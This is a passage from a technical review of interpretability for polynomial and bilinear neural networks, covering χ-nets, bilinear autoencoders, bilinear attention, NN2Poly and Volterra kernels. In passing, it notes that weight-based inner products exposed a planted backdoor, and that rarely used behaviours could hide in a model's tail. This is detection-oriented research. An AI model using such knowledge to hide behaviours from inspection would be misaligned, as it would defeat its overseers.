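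Leaving out the nonlinearity seems to hurt performance less in language models. On TinyStories, Pearce and colleagues measured a loss of 1.337 for bilinear layers and 1.321 for SwiGLU after equal amounts of data, and 1.337 against 1.336 after equal training time. Riggs, in *Tensor transformer variants are surprisingly performant*, trained models of about 500 million parameters and found that bilinear and SwiGLU layers performed about the same. Replacing the attention softmax with a polynomial as well raised the amount of data needed by about 4 percent. Riggs warns that the comparison is rough, and smaller models in the same experiments did much worse with the polynomial variants, perhaps because their settings had been tuned for ordinary transformers. Nobody in this line of work has reported a bilinear model close to the size of today's leading systems. *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in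 Closed Form* calls a bilinear base model an unconventional design choice, and the main practical objection is that almost all the models people worry about aren't built this way.

*Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability* (2024) extends the algebra to the convolutional layers of game-playing agents. A convolutional layer applies the same weights to every small patch of the image, so the interaction matrix covers the pixels of one patch. Its eigenvectors are small filters, which the paper calls eigenfilters. The layer slides each one across the image, squares the result and multiplies it by the eigenvalue.

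Nema, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias*, ask whether a component of the interaction matrix can be removed without damage to the others, which would make it possible to delete a single ability from a model. Their argument follows $Q$ during training toward a target matrix $Q^\star$. If $c_i$ is the current size of component $i$ and $s_i$ its target, they derive

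$$\dot c_i = -(a_i^2+b_i^2)(c_i - s_i)$$

where $a_i$ and $b_i$ measure how strongly the two weight matrices already contain that component. No other component appears in the equation, so each one grows or shrinks independently. In controlled tasks such as arithmetic modulo 97, they report that bilinear networks forget selected material more cleanly than ReLU networks do.

The derivation assumes a good deal, however. It supposes that $Q$ lines up with the components of the target from early on, and it measures error on the matrix $Q$ itself. Real training measures error on outputs. Even if the inputs are independent standard normal variables, the expected squared error of the output is

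$$2\,\|Q-Q^\star\|_F^2 + \big(\text{tr}(Q-Q^\star)\big)^2$$

and the second term, the square of the summed errors of all the eigenvalues, ties the components together. Correlated inputs tie them together further. The equation is therefore a reason to look for separable components in a trained bilinear layer and no assurance of finding them.

### Quadratic features for ordinary models

One way around the shortage of bilinear models is to leave the model alone and make the autoencoder bilinear. Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, did this for Qwen3-0.6B, a small conventional language model. A feature in an ordinary sparse autoencoder is a single direction with a threshold. In theirs it is a quadratic function of the activations, $z_i = x^\top W_i\,x$, and the decoder tries to reconstruct all the products $x_jx_k$ instead of $x$ itself. Writing out those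 products would be too expensive, but the squared error needs only the features and a matrix $K$ of dot products between their coefficient matrices:

$$\text{error} = z^\top K z - 2\,z^\top z + \|x\|^4$$

Training on about 8 million tokens took ten minutes on a consumer graphics card.

This lets one feature describe a curved or clustered arrangement that an ordinary autoencoder would break into many pieces. Describing a circle, for instance, requires adding two squared directions. Dooms and Gauderis combined features that tended to interact, took the eigenvectors of the combined matrix and plotted the three-dimensional space spanned by the most important ones. In one such space, the first digits of years lay on an off-centre circle. They inspected about 50 spaces, and roughly half showed some structure beyond straight lines. The weights alone determine each space, but the researchers still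 had to project text onto it to find out what it represented.

Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, compared three kinds of feature for reconstructing activations in the 0.8-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5. Single squared directions did worst, sparse combinations of them did better, and unrestricted quadratic functions did best. Most of the sparse combinations needed at most five dimensions, while the unrestricted functions used nearly all the available dimensions, so the training method had to impose the low rank.

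They describe the sum of two squared directions as a detector for "$w_1$ and $w_2$", and the difference as a detector for "$w_1$ and not $w_2$". The first label is imprecise because the sum $(w_1\cdot x)^2 + (w_2\cdot x)^2$ passes any threshold if just one of its terms is large enough, as the truncated AND does. A real conjunction needs the product $(w_1\cdot x)(w_2\cdot x)$, which requires a negative eigenvalue as well as a positive one. The features also can't distinguish $x$ from $-x$, since both have the same products. Neither paper tests whether the language model uses these features, for example by removing one and observing the output. Dooms and colleagues call that the most important next step.

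Because the features are polynomials, one can compare two autoencoders exactly from their weights. Dooms and Gauderis found more than 99 percent similarity between autoencoders trained from different random starting points, but this comparison treats each autoencoder as a whole. Dooms and colleagues matched features one by one, across autoencoders that differed only in how strongly training encouraged sparsity. Individual features agreed by 15 to 50 percent, while the spaces they spanned together agreed by more than 90 percent at similar levels of sparsity. Dooms and colleagues conclude that asking which set of features is the true one may be less useful than asking which is easier to interpret. When reading a few of the components, it is safer to make claims about the space they span together than about each one, because a slightly different training run would have divided that space differently.

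## Stacking polynomial layers into deep networks

A single bilinear layer can only multiply its inputs in pairs. If a second bilinear layer takes the first one's outputs as its inputs, it multiplies pairs of quadratic expressions, and its own outputs have degree 4. Write $B^{(1)}$ and $B^{(2)}$ for the bilinear tensors of the two layers and $h_a$ for the outputs of the first. Then

$$y_c = \sum_{a,b} B^{(2)}_{cab}\,h_a h_b = \sum_{i,j,k,l}\Big(\sum_{a,b} B^{(2)}_{cab}\,B^{(1)}_{aij}\,B^{(1)}_{bkl}\Big)\,x_ix_jx_kx_l$$

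Each additional bilinear layer doubles the degree, so $L$ layers reach degree $2^L$. For activations of degree $K$, *Low-Rank Tensor Decompositions for the Theory of Neural Networks* (2025) gives the degree of an $L$-layer network as $K^{L-1}$, since the last layer has no activation function.

If the layers have no biases, every term has degree exactly $2^L$. Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025), in *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, argue that this harms generalisation, because real problems often depend on terms of low degree. They therefore append the constant 1 to the input. A layer can then pass a feature on unchanged by multiplying it by 1, so the stack can contain terms of every degree up to $2^L$. In a transformer, the residual stream adds another linear term.

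Three stacked bilinear layers of width 768 compute a polynomial of degree 8, and ten compute one of degree 1,024. Even at degree 8, storing the coefficients of a single output would take 13 exabytes.

### Storing the coefficients as a tree

The large bracket in the formula above contains one copy of the second layer's tensor and two copies of the first layer's. Three layers would give one copy of the third layer's tensor, two of the second's and four of the first's. Drawn as a diagram, the copies form a tree, with the output at the root and one copy of the input at the end of each branch. The copies within a layer are identical, so a computer only has to store each layer once. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues point out that storage therefore grows in proportion to the number of layers, which is the logarithm of the degree.

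The network that Dooms and Gauderis's group studied most closely has three bilinear layers of width 256. Its full tensor would have about $1.9 \times 10^{19}$ entries for each output, counting the constant as an extra input. The layers' six weight matrices, two per layer, have about 400,000 entries in total.

*A gentle introduction to tensor networks* (2025) considers two other compact formats, both of which work poorly with so many factors. A sum of rank-one tensors needs too many terms. The Tucker format uses a matrix to reduce the size of each index, but its core tensor has as many indices as the original. With a thousand indices, a core with only two values per index would still have $2^{1000}$ entries. A tree avoids this by combining only a few indices at a time. It also has a single path between any two points, so cutting any connection splits it into two parts. At each cut, we can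 treat the whole tensor as a matrix linking the two parts and apply ordinary matrix methods.

An entry of the tree's tensor is not yet a coefficient of the polynomial, however. We can make each layer symmetric in its two inputs, as with a single layer. The degree-4 tensor then stays the same if we swap $i$ with $j$, $k$ with $l$, or the first pair with the second, but it may change if we swap $j$ with $k$. To get the coefficient of $x_1x_2x_3x_4$, a researcher has to add up all 24 orderings of the indices, and some of these may cancel. Consider a network whose first layer computes $x_1x_2$, $x_3x_4$, $x_1x_3$ and $x_2x_4$, and whose second layer computes

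$$(x_1x_2)(x_3x_4) - (x_1x_3)(x_2x_4)$$

The output is zero for every input, yet sixteen entries of the tree's tensor are nonzero. In a stack, then, different tensors can represent the same function, although equal tensors still guarantee equal functions. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues nevertheless symmetrise layer by layer, because symmetrising over all the indices would require building the full tensor and would destroy the tree.

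### Norms and inner products, one layer at a time

We compare two coefficient tensors using their inner product, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. The norm of a tensor, which measures its size, is the square root of its inner product with itself. We can use the tree to compute both without writing out the tensors.

Take two networks of the same shape, with layer tensors $A^{(i)}$ and $B^{(i)}$. Let $G^{(i)}_{ab}$ be the inner product between the coefficient tensor of unit $a$ after layer $i$ of one network and that of unit $b$ after layer $i$ of the other. These numbers form the Gram matrix of the layer. At the input, each unit is just one of the $x$'s, so $G^{(0)}$ is the identity matrix. Each unit in a later layer is a weighted sum of products of earlier units, and the inner product of two such products is the product of their inner products. Therefore

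$$G^{(i)}_{ab} = \sum_{c,d,e,f} A^{(i)}_{acd}\,B^{(i)}_{bef}\,G^{(i-1)}_{ce}\,G^{(i-1)}_{df}$$

The diagonal entries of the last Gram matrix add up to the inner product of the two whole networks.

For example, let the first layer compute $h_1 = x_1^2$ and $h_2 = x_1x_2$, and let the second compute $y = h_1h_2 = x_1^3x_2$. The interaction matrix of $h_1$ has a single 1, and that of $h_2$ has two entries of one half. Their squared norms are 1 and $\tfrac12$, and their inner product with each other is 0. The second layer's interaction matrix also has two entries of one half, and the recursion gives

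$$\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12\cdot 1\cdot\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12\cdot 1 = \tfrac14$$

The full tensor of $x_1^3x_2$ has sixteen entries, four of them equal to $\tfrac14$ and the rest zero, so its squared norm is also $\tfrac14$. The direct calculation is as easy as the recursion here, but only the recursion is possible at degree 1,024.

For a bilinear layer written as $D\big((Lx)\odot(Rx)\big)$, even the three-way tensors are unnecessary. With subscripts for the two networks and $G$ for the previous Gram matrix, the next one is

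$$\tfrac12\,D_A\Big[(L_A G L_B^\top)\odot(R_A G R_B^\top) + (L_A G R_B^\top)\odot(R_A G L_B^\top)\Big]D_B^\top$$

(Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues omit the $\tfrac12$, which cancels when they divide by the norms.) The comparison that exposed the planted backdoor uses inner products of this kind.

The recursion has the same weakness as the tree, though. It gives a norm of $\tfrac12$ for the network above that always outputs zero, because the norm of a stack includes everything its layers compute, even terms that cancel before they reach the output.

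### Orthogonalise, diagonalise, truncate

Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues call their architecture a χ-net, short for "Compositionally and Hierarchically Interpretable network". It consists of a linear embedding, $L$ bilinear layers and a linear output map.

Reading such a stack layer by layer raises a problem that a single layer doesn't have, because the stack's function doesn't determine the hidden units between layers. Inserting any invertible matrix after one layer and its inverse before the next changes those hidden units but leaves the function the same. A researcher therefore has to choose which hidden directions to look at. Dooms and colleagues propose an algorithm that chooses them by their importance to the whole network. The function constrains the hidden units more in networks that raise each neuron separately to a fixed power. According to *Low-Rank Tensor Decompositions for the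 Theory of Neural Networks*, the weights of such a network can be recovered from its function whenever the weights of every pair of successive layers can be recovered from that pair's function.

Orthogonalisation works from the input upwards. It flattens each layer's tensor into a matrix with one row per output and one column per pair of inputs. A standard factorisation splits this matrix into a small square matrix $R$ and a wide matrix $Q$ with orthonormal rows. $Q$ replaces the layer's matrix, and $R$ moves into the next layer, where it acts on both inputs. The network still computes the same function, but every layer's Gram matrix is now the identity, and all the information about size is in the output map $u$.

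Diagonalisation works back down. At each connection between layers, it computes a different Gram matrix, which measures how strongly the whole network depends on each hidden direction there. It starts from $H^{(L+1)} = u^\top u$ and continues with

$$H^{(i)}_{jj'} = \sum_{c,c',k} Q^{(i)}_{cjk}\,H^{(i+1)}_{cc'}\,Q^{(i)}_{c'j'k}$$

Each layer has two inputs, and the sum over $k$ contracts the one not under study. This works only because orthogonalisation has reduced everything below $k$ to the identity. The eigenvectors of $H^{(i)}$ are the hidden directions to examine. Their eigenvalues are the squared singular values of the matrix we get by flattening the whole network at that connection. All copies of a connection in the tree share eigenvectors, so one calculation per layer is enough.

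Rank truncation inside the network keeps the directions with the largest eigenvalues and deletes the rest. It can shrink every layer at once.

For $L$ layers of width $h$, time grows as $L\cdot h^4$ and memory as $h^3$. Memory runs out first. One layer's tensor has 17 million entries at width 256 but 69 billion at width 4,096, which take up 275 gigabytes at four bytes each.

The error bound says how much may be deleted. Let $s_1 \ge s_2 \ge \dots$ be the singular values at a connection. If at every connection the deleted ones satisfy

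$$\sum_{\text{deleted}} s_k^2 \;\le\; \frac{\epsilon^2}{2^{L+1}-1}\,\sum_{\text{all}} s_k^2$$

then the tensor of the truncated network differs from the original by at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of the original's norm. The denominator is the number of cuts in the unfolded tree. For three layers it is 15, so an error of at most 10 percent allows each cut to delete one part in 1,500 of the squared norm. For ten layers the allowance is about one part in 200,000, and for 32 layers about one part in 860 billion. The actual error may be far smaller than this worst case, but the guarantee becomes useless quickly as depth grows. It also applies to coefficients rather than to answers. Dooms and colleagues leave a bound on the network's loss to future work.

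### House numbers

They converted the images in SVHN, a dataset of house-number digits cropped from street photographs, to greyscale and tested the method on them. A linear model classifies only 23 percent of the digits correctly.

| Hidden layers | Highest degree of the χ-net | χ-net accuracy | ReLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 83.8% | 85.7% |
| 2 | 4 | 84.2% | 86.4% |
| 3 | 8 | 85.4% | 87.3% |
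| 4 | 16 | 86.5% | 88.0% |

The χ-nets trail the ReLU networks by 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points at every depth, so the abstract's description of their accuracy as equal is generous. A ReLU network with one hidden layer does slightly better than a χ-net with three. ReLU networks also kept improving with more passes over the same data, while χ-nets sometimes did not. For reading coefficients, the more striking result is that products of two inputs raise χ-net accuracy from 23 to 83.8 percent, and raising the permitted degree from 2 to 16 adds only another 2.7 points.

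In the three-layer model, Dooms and colleagues could delete about 70 percent of the hidden dimensions with no drop in accuracy, and about 90 percent with a small drop. The loss unexpectedly dipped at around 90 percent. They don't know why, but suggest that the network has a core that generalises and a long tail of spurious correlations, and that removing part of the tail disrupts the model while removing all of it helps. If so, the tail might also contain a rarely used behaviour, and removing that behaviour would not show up in test accuracy.

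An ordinary singular value decomposition applied to each layer separately reveals none of this structure. The next figures are effective dimensions, which give little weight to directions with small singular values.

| Method | Into layer 1 | Into layer 2 | Into layer 3 | Out of layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each layer separately | 83.4 | 165.9 | 100.5 | 229.2 |
| Whole network | 2.1 | 3.3 | 13.3 | 5.7 |

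A direction can be large within one layer and still matter little because later layers make little use of it. Only a method that takes the later layers into account can detect this. The constant input partly explains the contrast, because it is so dominant that it reduces the values in the lower row. Leaving it out gives about 14 effective dimensions at every layer, still far fewer than the separate decompositions suggest.

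In the first two layers, interactions with the constant make up about 90 percent of the norm of the interaction matrices. A feature multiplied by a constant is a linear term, so these layers mostly add features rather than multiply them together.

A network with one input shows what this does to the degree. Suppose each layer computes $h + \epsilon h^2$ for some small $\epsilon$. Two layers give

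$$x + 2\epsilon x^2 + 2\epsilon^2x^3 + \epsilon^3x^4$$

Each real multiplication contributes a factor of $\epsilon$, so a term of degree $k$ carries $\epsilon^{k-1}$, and three layers would end in $\epsilon^7x^8$. In the SVHN model, the third layer multiplies without this factor, so only the six real multiplications in the layers below weaken a degree-8 term. If the remaining 10 percent is a share of the squared norm, each of those six is about a third as strong as the linear part, and together they reduce the term by a factor of about 700. Most of what this network computes is quadratic, although its formal degree is 8. It mainly computes linear features of the image and multiplies them in pairs in the last layer.

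Someone who reads only the degree-2 terms would therefore see most of this network, measured by its coefficients. The higher-degree terms may still matter on unusual inputs, because making an input ten times larger multiplies a quadratic term by a hundred and a degree-8 term by a hundred million. Dooms and colleagues truncated the rank, not the degree, so they did not measure how accurate the quadratic part would be on its own.

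The near-linearity let them reuse the eigenvector method for single layers. They computed the main eigenvectors for each digit in the last layer and traced them back to the pixels as if the first two layers were linear. The resulting pictures looked like typical digits, and the negative eigenvectors often showed a stroke that would turn one digit into another, such as the one that closes the top of a 5 to make it look like a 9. But the strongest components could still be misleading. For one image of a 3 that resembled a 9, the feature with the largest positive effect was one for 9. The network still classified the image as a 3, by a small margin, because many weaker negative features lowered the score for 9.

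### Attention as a polynomial

Write $x_t$ for the vector of the token at position $t$, $M_1$ and $M_2$ for the two matrices that produce the scores, and $W$ for the matrix that produces the copied content. In bilinear attention, the polynomial substitute that Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues use, a head's output at position $t$ is

$$\sum_{s\le t}(x_t^\top M_1x_s)\,(x_t^\top M_2x_s)\;Wx_s$$

Of the five factors in each term, two come from the current token and three from a single earlier one, except when $s=t$, where all five come from the same token. The contributions of earlier tokens add up, so a researcher can study them one pair of positions at a time. In softmax attention, the denominator includes every token, so changing one token alters the weight on all the others. Patterns that multiply three tokens together need a second bilinear attention layer. These models use rotary position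 embeddings, which make $M_1$ and $M_2$ depend on the distance between the two tokens, so the coefficients behave like a Volterra kernel with one lag.

With attention layers, the degree grows even faster than in a stack of bilinear layers. Two attention layers reach degree 25. A transformer block with one attention layer and one bilinear MLP multiplies the degree by ten, so twelve blocks would reach degree $10^{12}$. The residual stream also adds terms of many lower degrees.

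### What normalisation does to exactness

Because high-degree terms magnify any change in the size of the input, practical networks keep their activations in check by normalising them. Transformers usually divide each token's vector by its root mean square $r(x)$ before every layer. A bilinear layer $B$ that reads from the residual stream and adds to it then computes

$$x + \frac{B(x,x)}{r(x)^2} = \frac{r(x)^2\,x + B(x,x)}{r(x)^2}$$

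Since $r(x)^2$ is a quadratic polynomial, the result is a ratio of two polynomials. The numerator has degree 3, and each further layer multiplies its degree by three instead of two. The bigger problem for reading coefficients is that the balance between the linear and quadratic parts now depends on the length of $x$, so a coefficient no longer means the same thing for every input. Bilinear attention is worse, because an odd number of normalised factors leaves a square root in the formula.

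The χ-net avoids the problem by dividing by an average taken over a batch of training images. After training, this average is a fixed number, which Dooms and colleagues merge into the neighbouring weight matrix, so the finished network is exactly polynomial. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a language model with 2.9 million parameters, two bilinear attention layers and no MLPs. They normalised only once, just before the output map, dividing by a number computed from the first token's vector. This rescales the scores of all possible next tokens by the same factor. The polynomial alone therefore determines which token ranks first, but not how confident the model is.

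Some evidence suggests that exactness is worth preserving. *Reading Why* (2026) studies a small text classifier that is a single polynomial once the normalising sums in its attention are held fixed. Integrated gradients, a method that divides a model's score among the input words, splits the score of such a model exactly. Replacing the bilinear layer with a conventional GELU layer lowered accuracy only slightly, from 79.0 to 77.1 percent, but the shares no longer added up to the score. The median gap was only 0.004, but the largest was 6. The word ranking also got worse: the top-ranked word changed the answer in 27 percent of pairs, down from 45, and agreement with human annotators fell from 0.53 to 0.46. A variant with softmax attention did much worse on every measure, but it is weak evidence about softmax because it trained poorly without the normalisation that softmax models usually have.

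### What polynomial architectures cost

Deep polynomial networks predate attempts to interpret them. Chrysos and colleagues published *Deep Polynomial Neural Networks* in 2020, and Dooms and colleagues cite it for the idea of factoring high-degree tensors to limit the number of parameters. In *PowerSoftmax*, Zimerman, Adir and colleagues (2024) list the same work among several reports that polynomial networks become unstable as they grow, and it remains unclear whether the approach can compete at scale.

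The most direct test for language models is still Riggs's, in which bilinear MLPs and bilinear attention together needed about 4 percent more data. Riggs's own estimate of the true difference is wider, from 15 percent worse to 10 percent better than softmax attention. Besides settings tuned for ordinary transformers, several things make the figure uncertain:

- Softmax attention ran much faster in practice, because it has highly optimised code and bilinear attention has none. Riggs compared the models as if each training step took equally long.
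- In principle bilinear attention can be the cheaper of the two on long texts, since its cost can grow in proportion to length instead of the square of length. With heads of width 128, the advantage begins at roughly 16,000 tokens.
- Bilinear attention uses two sets of score matrices, which gave the model about 10 percent more parameters. Riggs tried a softmax variant that also has two sets as a fairer baseline, but it performed so badly that a bug or poor settings may be to blame.

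Riggs's models also normalised their activations and the vectors that produce the attention scores, so they were not exact polynomials. The 4 percent penalty is therefore for an architecture close to the one that the algebra requires. Pearce and colleagues found that bilinear MLPs alone reduce sample efficiency, by 6 percent according to Dooms and colleagues.

Newer and larger results come from groups with other goals. In *Scaling Context Requires Rethinking Attention*, Gelada, Buckman and colleagues (2025) aimed to reduce the compute needed to train on long texts. They replaced softmax's exponential with a fixed power, which lets the model summarise everything it has read in a state of constant size. On texts of 65,536 tokens, their models reached a lower loss than softmax attention for the same amount of compute, and with squared scores the attention code ran 8.6 times faster than a leading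 softmax implementation. They measured only how well the models predicted general text, and they found that training on such long contexts was rarely the best use of a given amount of compute. Their attention also divides by the sum of the scores, so it is a ratio of polynomials, and they left the rest of the transformer largely unchanged.

Zimerman and colleagues trained the largest of these networks, polynomial transformers with up to 32 layers and 1.4 billion parameters. The largest earlier polynomial transformer they mention had 100 million parameters. They report reasoning and in-context learning comparable to those of standard transformers of the same size. They wanted to run language models on encrypted data. Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on data it can't read, but the common schemes support only polynomial operations.

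That is good evidence that a polynomial can be a capable language model, but Zimerman and colleagues' model became a polynomial only after training. During training, attention raised each score to an even power and divided the result by the sum of all such powers. A further round of training pushed the inputs of every non-polynomial part into a narrow range. Zimerman and colleagues then replaced the divisions, normalisations and activation functions with polynomials that match them closely within that range. Outside that range the approximation can be very poor, because a high-degree polynomial grows without limit where the function it approximates may stay flat. The finished model's coefficients therefore describe it exactly for every input, but they closely describe the original trained model only for inputs that keep all its layers within the chosen ranges.

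## Taylor and Volterra expansions of trained networks

Zimerman and colleagues had to train their transformers further before they could replace the activation functions with polynomials. In principle, a Taylor expansion requires no further training. A researcher takes a trained network, replaces each activation function with the first few terms of its Taylor series, multiplies out layer by layer, and combines the terms that contain the same product of inputs. The coefficients then follow from the weights and the derivatives of the activation function at one point.

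Take a single neuron whose activation function is tanh, an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. Around zero,

$$\tanh z = z - \frac{z^3}{3} + \frac{2z^5}{15} - \frac{17z^7}{315} + \dots$$

Suppose the neuron's pre-activation, the weighted sum that enters the activation function, is $z = \tfrac12 + x_1 + x_2$. Keeping two terms of the series and multiplying out gives

$$z - \frac{z^3}{3} = \frac{11}{24} + \frac34(x_1+x_2) - \frac12(x_1+x_2)^2 - \frac13(x_1+x_2)^3$$

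The series for tanh has no even powers, but the bias of $\tfrac12$ produces a quadratic part, in which the coefficient of $x_1x_2$ is −1.

These are not yet the neuron's own Taylor coefficients. When both inputs are zero, the pre-activation is $\tfrac12$, so the exact coefficients come from the derivatives of tanh at $\tfrac12$. The two sets can differ a good deal:

| Coefficient of | Series cut after $z^3$ | Series cut after $z^7$ | Exact |
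|---|---|---|---|
| constant | 0.458 | 0.462 | 0.462 |
| $(x_1+x_2)$ | 0.750 | 0.786 | 0.786 |
| $(x_1+x_2)^2$ | −0.500 | −0.369 | −0.363 |
| $(x_1+x_2)^3$ | −0.333 | −0.118 | −0.094 |

The term in $z^5$ affects the quadratic coefficient because the bias can supply three of the five factors. Anyone interpreting a low-degree coefficient therefore needs to know how many terms of the activation's series were used to compute it.

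### The bookkeeping in NN2Poly

*NN2Poly* (Morala, Cifuentes and colleagues, 2021) turned this procedure into an algorithm for MLPs of any depth. The algorithm builds two polynomials in the original inputs for every neuron, one for the pre-activation and one for the output.

1. In the first hidden layer, the pre-activation is already a polynomial of degree 1. Its coefficients are the neuron's weights and bias.
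2. Substituting this polynomial into the Taylor series of the activation function gives the polynomial for the neuron's output.
3. Each pre-activation in the next layer is a weighted sum of those outputs, so its coefficients are weighted sums of theirs.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat up to the output. For a classifier, the algorithm stops before the softmax and returns one polynomial per class.

The second step takes most of the work. Let the pre-activation be a sum of terms with coefficients $\beta_k$, and let $g$ be the activation function, with its series cut after degree $q$. The output coefficient for a given product of inputs is

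$$\sum_{n=0}^{q}\frac{g^{(n)}(0)}{n!}\;\sum\;\frac{n!}{n_1!\,n_2!\cdots}\;\prod_k \beta_k^{\,n_k}$$

The inner sum covers every way of choosing $n$ terms that multiply to the desired product. Term $k$ is chosen $n_k$ times, and the fraction with factorials is the number of possible orderings.

To find these choices, Morala and colleagues write the product as a multiset, a set that allows repeats, and list the ways to split it into groups. The product $x_1^2x_2$ becomes $\{1,1,2\}$, which can stay whole or split into $\{1\},\{1,2\}$ or $\{2\},\{1,1\}$ or $\{1\},\{1\},\{2\}$. If the pre-activation has degree 2, it has no cubic term, which rules out leaving the multiset whole. With tanh cut after $z^3$, the coefficient of $x_1^2x_2$ is then

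$$-\frac13\Big[3\beta_1^2\beta_2 + 6\beta_0\big(\beta_1\beta_{12}+\beta_2\beta_{11}\big)\Big]$$

The bias term $\beta_0$ appears because a split into two groups needs a constant as its third factor.

The product $x_1^2x_2x_3$ has eleven splits, and the number grows quickly. The algorithm saves time by listing the splits once for each pattern of repeats, since $\{2,3,3,5\}$ splits in the same ways as $\{1,1,2,3\}$ with the labels changed.

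Capping the degree saves more computation. Four hidden layers with cubic series would give a polynomial of degree 81. Morala and colleagues observe that the high-degree coefficients tend to be close to zero, and they drop every term above degree 2 or 3 at each layer. Dropping these terms doesn't change the remaining coefficients. Multiplication never lowers a term's degree, so a degree-5 term in one layer can't contribute to a degree-3 term in the next.

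### Training a network to suit the expansion

The expansion around zero is accurate only when pre-activations stay near zero. Morala and colleagues keep them there during training by scaling the inputs to between −1 and 1 and requiring the absolute values of each hidden neuron's weights, including its bias, to add up to 1. The first layer's pre-activations then stay between −1 and 1. Since tanh maps this interval into itself, the same limit holds in every later hidden layer. The output layer needs no constraint because it is linear.

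They tested the constraint by training two otherwise identical networks, one with it and one without, on 500 noisy samples of the function $4x_1 - 3x_2x_3$. Each network had three hidden layers of 100 tanh neurons. The degree-3 polynomial closely matched the constrained network but not the unconstrained one, whose pre-activations spread out more in the deeper layers. In ten more constrained networks, the terms with the largest average coefficients were $x_2x_3$ and $x_1$, the two terms in the original function. The constraint also slowed learning.

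A broader simulation included networks with one to seven hidden layers and two other activation functions, the sigmoid $1/(1+e^{-z})$ and softplus, $\ln(1+e^z)$. For tanh, the mismatch between network and polynomial was small but grew with depth. The sigmoid and softplus networks seemed even easier to approximate, but they had trouble learning the data, so their close match is weak evidence of how well the method handles a network that has learned something complicated.

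On real data, the constrained networks gave sensible coefficients. A degree-3 polynomial in the 13 variables of the Boston house-price dataset has 560 coefficients, more than the 404 training rows, yet the polynomials followed the networks' predictions closely. The largest coefficients, averaged over ten networks, showed price rising with the number of rooms and falling with poverty and crime.

The task in Covertype, the other real dataset, is to predict the type of forest on a patch of land from 54 variables. The network had about 26,000 weights and classified 71.7 percent of the patches correctly.

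| Highest degree | Coefficients per class | Agreement with the network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 99.34% |
| 2 | 1,540 | 99.34% |
| 3 | 29,260 | 95.31% |

A linear function of the inputs reproduced almost every decision, so this network had learned little more than a linear classifier, despite its three hidden layers. The aspen polynomial also had a negative coefficient for elevation, which is a mistake because aspen grows at high altitude, and the network never predicted aspen.

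Adding the cubic terms increased the squared error roughly tenfold for most classes. Morala and colleagues explain that a longer Taylor polynomial is accurate over a wider range, but its error grows faster outside that range. So adding a degree doesn't necessarily make the polynomial a better approximation of the network.

The need for constraints also limits which networks the method suits. Morala and colleagues present NN2Poly as a tool for networks that already exist, but *nn2poly* (Morala, Cifuentes and colleagues, 2024), the article on their software, states that the approximation requires weight constraints during training. The algorithm can still be run on a model trained without these constraints, but the resulting polynomial may not resemble the model.

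### Convolutional networks as Volterra series

The same calculation gives Volterra kernels when the inputs are spread over time or space. It dates to 1994, when Wray and Green computed a neural network's kernels from its weights. *Toward Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks from Volterra Convolution Perspective* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) extended it to convolutional networks, which suit it well because they apply the same weights at every position.

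Suppose a filter $h$ slides over the signal, an activation function $\sigma$ acts on the result, and a second filter $g$ slides over that. Expanding $\sigma$ around zero and collecting the terms of degree $n$ gives the kernel

$$H_n(\tau_1,\dots,\tau_n) = \frac{\sigma^{(n)}(0)}{n!}\sum_k g(k)\,h(\tau_1-k)\cdots h(\tau_n-k)$$

Each value of $k$ contributes one shifted copy of $h$, multiplied by itself $n$ times and weighted by $g(k)$. The kernel is therefore a sum of as many rank-one tensors as $g$ has entries, whatever the degree. For $h=(1,1)$ and $g=(1,-1)$, the degree-2 kernel is proportional to

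$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0\\1&0&-1\\0&-1&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

which is the coefficient array of $(x_t+x_{t-1})^2-(x_{t-1}+x_{t-2})^2$. The two copies of $h$ overlap at the middle position, where their contributions cancel.

When layers are stacked, their degrees multiply, as in bilinear networks, and constants again produce terms of lower degree. If the first layer has a constant output $H_0$, the second layer's quadratic kernel can take $H_0$ in one slot and the first layer's linear term in the other. The result is linear in the input, so it adds to the linear kernel of the whole network.

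The kernels also get wider as layers are combined. Li and colleagues' digit classifier begins with three layers of 3 × 3 filters with a stride of 2, so each output of the third layer depends on a patch of 15 × 15 pixels. For each output channel, a linear kernel on that patch has 225 entries, a quadratic one about 51,000 and a cubic one about 11 million.

Li and colleagues tested the kernel formula on a randomly generated network with two filters, using terms up to degree 5. When inferring the kernels of a given network, they computed only those of degree 0 and 1, which they call the order-zero and order-one proxy kernels. In a network with three filters $h$, $g$ and $f$ and sigmoids between them, a blank input makes every first-layer sigmoid output $\tfrac12$, so every second-layer pre-activation is $s=\tfrac12\sum_k g(k)$. The degree-0 kernel is the network's response to a blank input, which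 equals $\sigma(s)$ times the sum of the entries of $f$. The degree-1 kernel is the gradient at a blank input, which equals $\tfrac14\sigma'(s)$ times the convolution of the three filters. Li and colleagues computed both kernels by replacing $\sigma$ with its series up to degree 5.

They also recovered the kernels without using the weights, by training a single convolutional layer, which they call a hacking network, to copy the original network's outputs. The layer's bias estimates the degree-0 kernel, and its filter estimates the degree-1 kernel. For a network with two filters, the direct calculation gave a degree-0 kernel of −0.41024 and the hacking network gave −0.41030. With three filters, the values were −0.01831 and −0.01830, and the degree-1 kernels also nearly matched.

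This agreement depends on the inputs being small. The hacking network performs a least-squares fit, which can differ greatly from a Taylor expansion once the inputs reach the curved part of the sigmoid. Li and colleagues normalised their random signals to have a norm of one. In their test of the degree-5 formula, the signal had 64 entries, so a typical pre-activation was about one eighth. A sigmoid is almost a straight line at that size, so the error of $6\times10^{-7}$ was to be expected.

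A trained network was harder to fit. Li and colleagues used a classifier that recognised 98.3 percent of handwritten digits, but fitted a hacking network only to its first three convolutions and their sigmoids, because a linear fit to the whole classifier had large errors. Even for this part, the mean squared error was 0.032. A sigmoid's output lies between 0 and 1, so its variance can't exceed 0.25, and at least 13 percent of the variance was therefore unexplained.

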